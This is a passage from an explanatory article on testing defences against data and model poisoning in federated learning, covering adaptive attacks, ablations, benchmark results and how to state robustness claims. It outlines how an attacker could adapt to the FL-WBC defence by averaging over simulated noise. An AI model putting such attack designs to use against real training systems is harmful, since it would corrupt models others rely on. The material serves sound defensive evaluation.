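Next, the tester gives the attacker more clients. An attacker with four clients can let two of them train honestly, so the best attack with four must do at least as much harm as the best attack with two. If the measured harm falls, the larger attack needs tuning. The defence's settings have to stay the same in this comparison, because a server that trims more values as the malicious share rises is running a different rule. Raising a limit on the size of the attacker's step can't weaken the best attack either. A longer step may do less harm because the server rejects it, but the attacker can still take a shorter one.

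The adaptive attack must also do at least as much harm as every fixed attack. If label flipping does more damage than the attack built for the defence, the tester should restart the search from label flipping. An attacker who sees the honest clients' updates must do at least as well as one who has to estimate them.

In federated learning, the right figure is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack, because a poisoning attacker has to choose one attack for the whole training run. Carlini and colleagues' advice for adversarial examples is to count an image as broken if any of the attacks fools the model on it, since an attacker can choose a different attack for each image. That advice does not carry over to poisoning. Suppose two poisoning attacks each leave 60% accuracy and cause errors on entirely different images. The right figure is 60%. Counting image by image would give 20%,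 but neither attack produces a model with accuracy that low.

To check whether the search for an attack has finished, the tester doubles the number of search steps, restarts and parameter settings and sees whether accuracy falls further. If it does, the earlier search stopped before finding the strongest attack.

Planting a weakness in the defence tests the attack more directly. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes hiding adversarial examples in a defence and checking whether the attack finds them. This test could have flagged 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. In federated learning, a tester could switch off the defence's checks for one layer of the network without telling the people running the attack. A good attack should soon move its harmful changes into that layer.

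Removing parts of a defence one at a time shows which ones provide the protection. FLAME, for example, filters updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, so a tester would run it three more times, leaving out a different part each time. The attack needs retuning for each version, because an attack tuned for the full defence may fail against a reduced one for that reason alone, making the missing part look useless. Some parts even weaken the defence they are added to. Used alone, training on adversarial examples gave about 50% accuracy under attack, but adding thermometer encoding lowered this to 30%.

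If a defence uses random numbers, the tester should first hold them constant and reveal them to the attacker. If the attack still fails, something else is wrong with it. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can make the numbers random again to measure how much protection the randomness adds.

Repeating each test over several seeds shows how much of a difference is due to chance, but picking the lowest of many results makes accuracy under attack look worse than it is. Suppose 15 attacks are equally strong, accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and each attack runs with five seeds. The lowest of the 15 averages will typically be about 2.3 points too low by chance. Rerunning that attack with new seeds and using only the new average removes this error.

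The last check is to have someone other than the designers attack the defence. Carlini and colleagues think designers can easily fool themselves when, after months of making a defence work, they have to try their hardest to break it. They estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested published defences for every ten that proposed new ones. The work involved may be part of the reason, since Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Designers can save outsiders this work by releasing the server code, settings, seeds and division of the data, along with a single command that runs the whole defence.

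### What fixed attacks can and cannot tell

The largest comparison in this field, *SoK* by Zhang and colleagues, uses mostly fixed attacks. Its benchmark, FLPoison, runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and with similar and dissimilar clients, for a total of 2,040 settings. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, under each of six attacks, averaged over all the defences. In the Gaussian noise attack, each malicious client sends random numbers.

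| Attack | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 95.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.3 | 66.5 |
| Fang | 50.5 | 60.9 |
| Sign flipping | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| Inner-product manipulation | 65.5 | 56.4 |
| Min-Sum | 65.7 | 57.3 |
| ALIE | 70.1 | 57.6 |

On CIFAR-10, random numbers did the most damage and ALIE did hardly any, but on MNIST ALIE did more damage than random numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute ALIE's poor result on CIFAR-10 to the small step its formula produces, so the 70.1% is weak evidence of how well the defences would resist a tuned version.

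An average over defences also can't rank attacks against a particular defence. Suppose noise leaves 10% accuracy under plain averaging and 74% under Krum, while a small, careful shift leaves 60% and 40%. Noise has the lower average accuracy, 42% against 50%, but the shift does far more damage to an operator who runs Krum. The paper gives averages for each attack and for each defence but no results for individual pairs, so an operator would have to run the benchmark's code to get them. The averages may not cover the same defences on both datasets, because FoolsGold stopped with errors on CIFAR-10.

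Fixed attacks are still an easy way to rule defences out. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks on the model's updates, at 72%. But attacks with a chosen target, most of them backdoors, succeeded 46% of the time against it, compared with 58% under plain averaging. An operator worried about backdoors can conclude, without building an adaptive attack, that FLTrust offers little protection in these settings.

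A good score does not justify such a conclusion. The same attacks succeeded only 9% of the time against MultiKrum, yet CHAMP, which adapts to the global model, reached 83% against it on CIFAR-10 in a different set-up. The benchmark includes one attack designed to beat a particular rule, the Krum version of the Fang attack, but this was a fixed attack whenever the server used a different rule.

### The mean and the minimum

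How a paper summarises its test results can reverse its conclusion. The invented figures below give accuracy, in per cent, for two defences, each under three fixed attacks and one attack built against that defence.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 80 | 70 |
| Stat-Opt | 78 | 69 |
| Dyn-Opt | 79 | 71 |
| Attack built for the defence | 41 | 66 |
| Mean | 69.5 | 69.0 |
| Minimum | 41 | 66 |

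A has a slightly higher mean, but B's minimum is 25 points higher. An attacker who can run all four attacks will choose the last one, so the minimum is the figure that matters. The mean also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. With 15 fixed attacks instead of three, all giving results like these, A's mean would rise to about 77% and B's would stay near 70%, although neither defence would be harder to break.

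The minimum also tends to be higher for a defence that was tested less thoroughly. If one person attacked A for a month and B for an afternoon, B's 66% may only reflect the shorter search. Comparing minimums is fair when both defences were attacked with equal effort. The minimum should also cover only attacks that the expected attacker could carry out. An operator who is sure that attackers can only change training data might reasonably prefer A if the attack that brought it down to 41% requires writing updates directly.

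### A claim that adaptation is impossible

Some designers argue that a defence needs no adaptive test because nobody could adapt to it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *FL-WBC* for a defence that runs on the honest clients and repairs the global model after an attack has succeeded.

They start from the question of why the damage lasts. Let $\delta$ be the change that an attack has made to the model's parameters. After an honest client takes one training step with learning rate $\eta$, what remains of that change is approximately

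$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (I-\eta H)\,\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the client's loss, which describe how its gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose there are two parameters, with second derivatives of 2 and 0 and no interaction between them, and $\eta=0.1$. Each step removes 20% of the attacker's change to the first parameter, and only 11% of it is left after ten steps. The change to the second parameter stays as it was, because honest training has no reason to correct it.

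In FL-WBC, each honest client compares successive training steps to look for parameters like the second one, and adds random noise to those parameters. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this defence on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against an attack that makes the model misclassify a chosen image. Five of the ten clients were malicious in each attacked round. With enough noise, the model's confidence in the false label dropped below 50% within five rounds, whereas the attack's effect lasted more than ten rounds under the median and the trimmed mean.

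They give three reasons why "no effective attack can be adapted" to this defence. The attacker can't see the honest clients' data, can't predict which clients the server will select next, and can't predict the noise.

All three statements reasonably describe what an attacker doesn't know. Fresh noise is also a legitimate secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, who accept secrets that a defender can easily replace and an attacker can't extract by querying the system. An attack designed to cancel one particular draw of the noise would fail.

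However, an attacker doesn't need to know the draw. FL-WBC runs on clients, so anyone who controls a client probably has its code and knows how it generates the noise. The malicious clients' own data can stand in for honest data, as in many of the attacks described earlier. The attacker can then simulate several rounds of honest training $K$ times, with new noise and a new selection of clients each time, and look for a change $\Delta$ that survives on average:

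$$\min_{\Delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_{\text{bad}}\big(T_k(w+\Delta)\big).$$

Here $w$ is the global model, $T_k$ is the $k$-th simulation and $L_{\text{bad}}$ is the loss on the attacker's false labels. Athalye and colleagues also averaged over random draws to defeat the defence that resized images at random.

A rough calculation shows what such an attack would have to achieve. Suppose each round of noise shifts the false label's score, relative to the correct label's, by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the false label starts with a lead of 2, it is still ahead 98% of the time after one round, 84% after four and 69% after 16. The noise weakens the attack, and honest training may speed this up. But the attacker can respond by building a larger lead or returning more often, and neither requires predicting the noise. Only an experiment can show whether the attacker could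 build such a lead without being noticed.

Sun, Li and colleagues had already built part of an adaptive attack. To support their explanation of why damage lasts, they added a penalty that steers the attacker's change towards parameters that honest training doesn't change, and in several rounds this made the attack last longer. They don't report testing this stronger attack against FL-WBC. They also prove that an attack's effect on the parameters must change by at least a certain amount if no further attack takes place, but this doesn't ensure that the false label disappears.

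A proper test would keep their settings and first fix the noise to values the attacker knows. It would then make the noise random again and compare how many rounds the original attack, the version with the penalty and the version averaged over simulations each last.

### Wording the claim

"Robust to adaptive attacks" is too vague to test because it sets no limit on how many clients the attacker controls. A critic can refute it by controlling nearly all of them, and a supporter can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. Athalye and colleagues recommend a specific claim that includes an accuracy, a limit on the attack and the attacker's level of access. A critic then has to stay within those terms. If a claim covers four malicious institutions, an attack that needs five is useful to know about but does not refute it.

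For federated learning, the claim should state the attacker, the training conditions, the attacks tried, the effort spent on them and the worst result. It should also give the accuracy without an attack and the accuracy of plain averaging under attack.

Readers can use the effort spent on an attack to judge how much weight the result deserves, but that effort shouldn't become a limit on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The number of training rounds can be a limit, because an attacker who rents more computers still can't make the server run more rounds.

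The following claim uses the consortium test and defence B from the table, with invented figures throughout:

> On CIFAR-10, defence B kept average accuracy at 66% under the most damaging attack tested. Accuracy was 73% without an attack, and plain averaging fell to 10% under the most damaging attack on it. Twenty institutions took part in all 100 rounds of FedAvg, with a Dirichlet data split at α = 0.5. Four of them were malicious. They shared their data, knew B's code and settings and wrote their own updates, but could not see honest updates. The tests used label flipping, Stat-Opt, Dyn-Opt and an attack that an outside team built for B. The team spent three weeks and 600 GPU hours on that attack, and doubling the search at the end lowered accuracy by less than one point. The 66% is an average over ten seeds not used for tuning, and the worst seed gave 62%. The tests did not cover backdoors,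 more than four malicious institutions or longer training.
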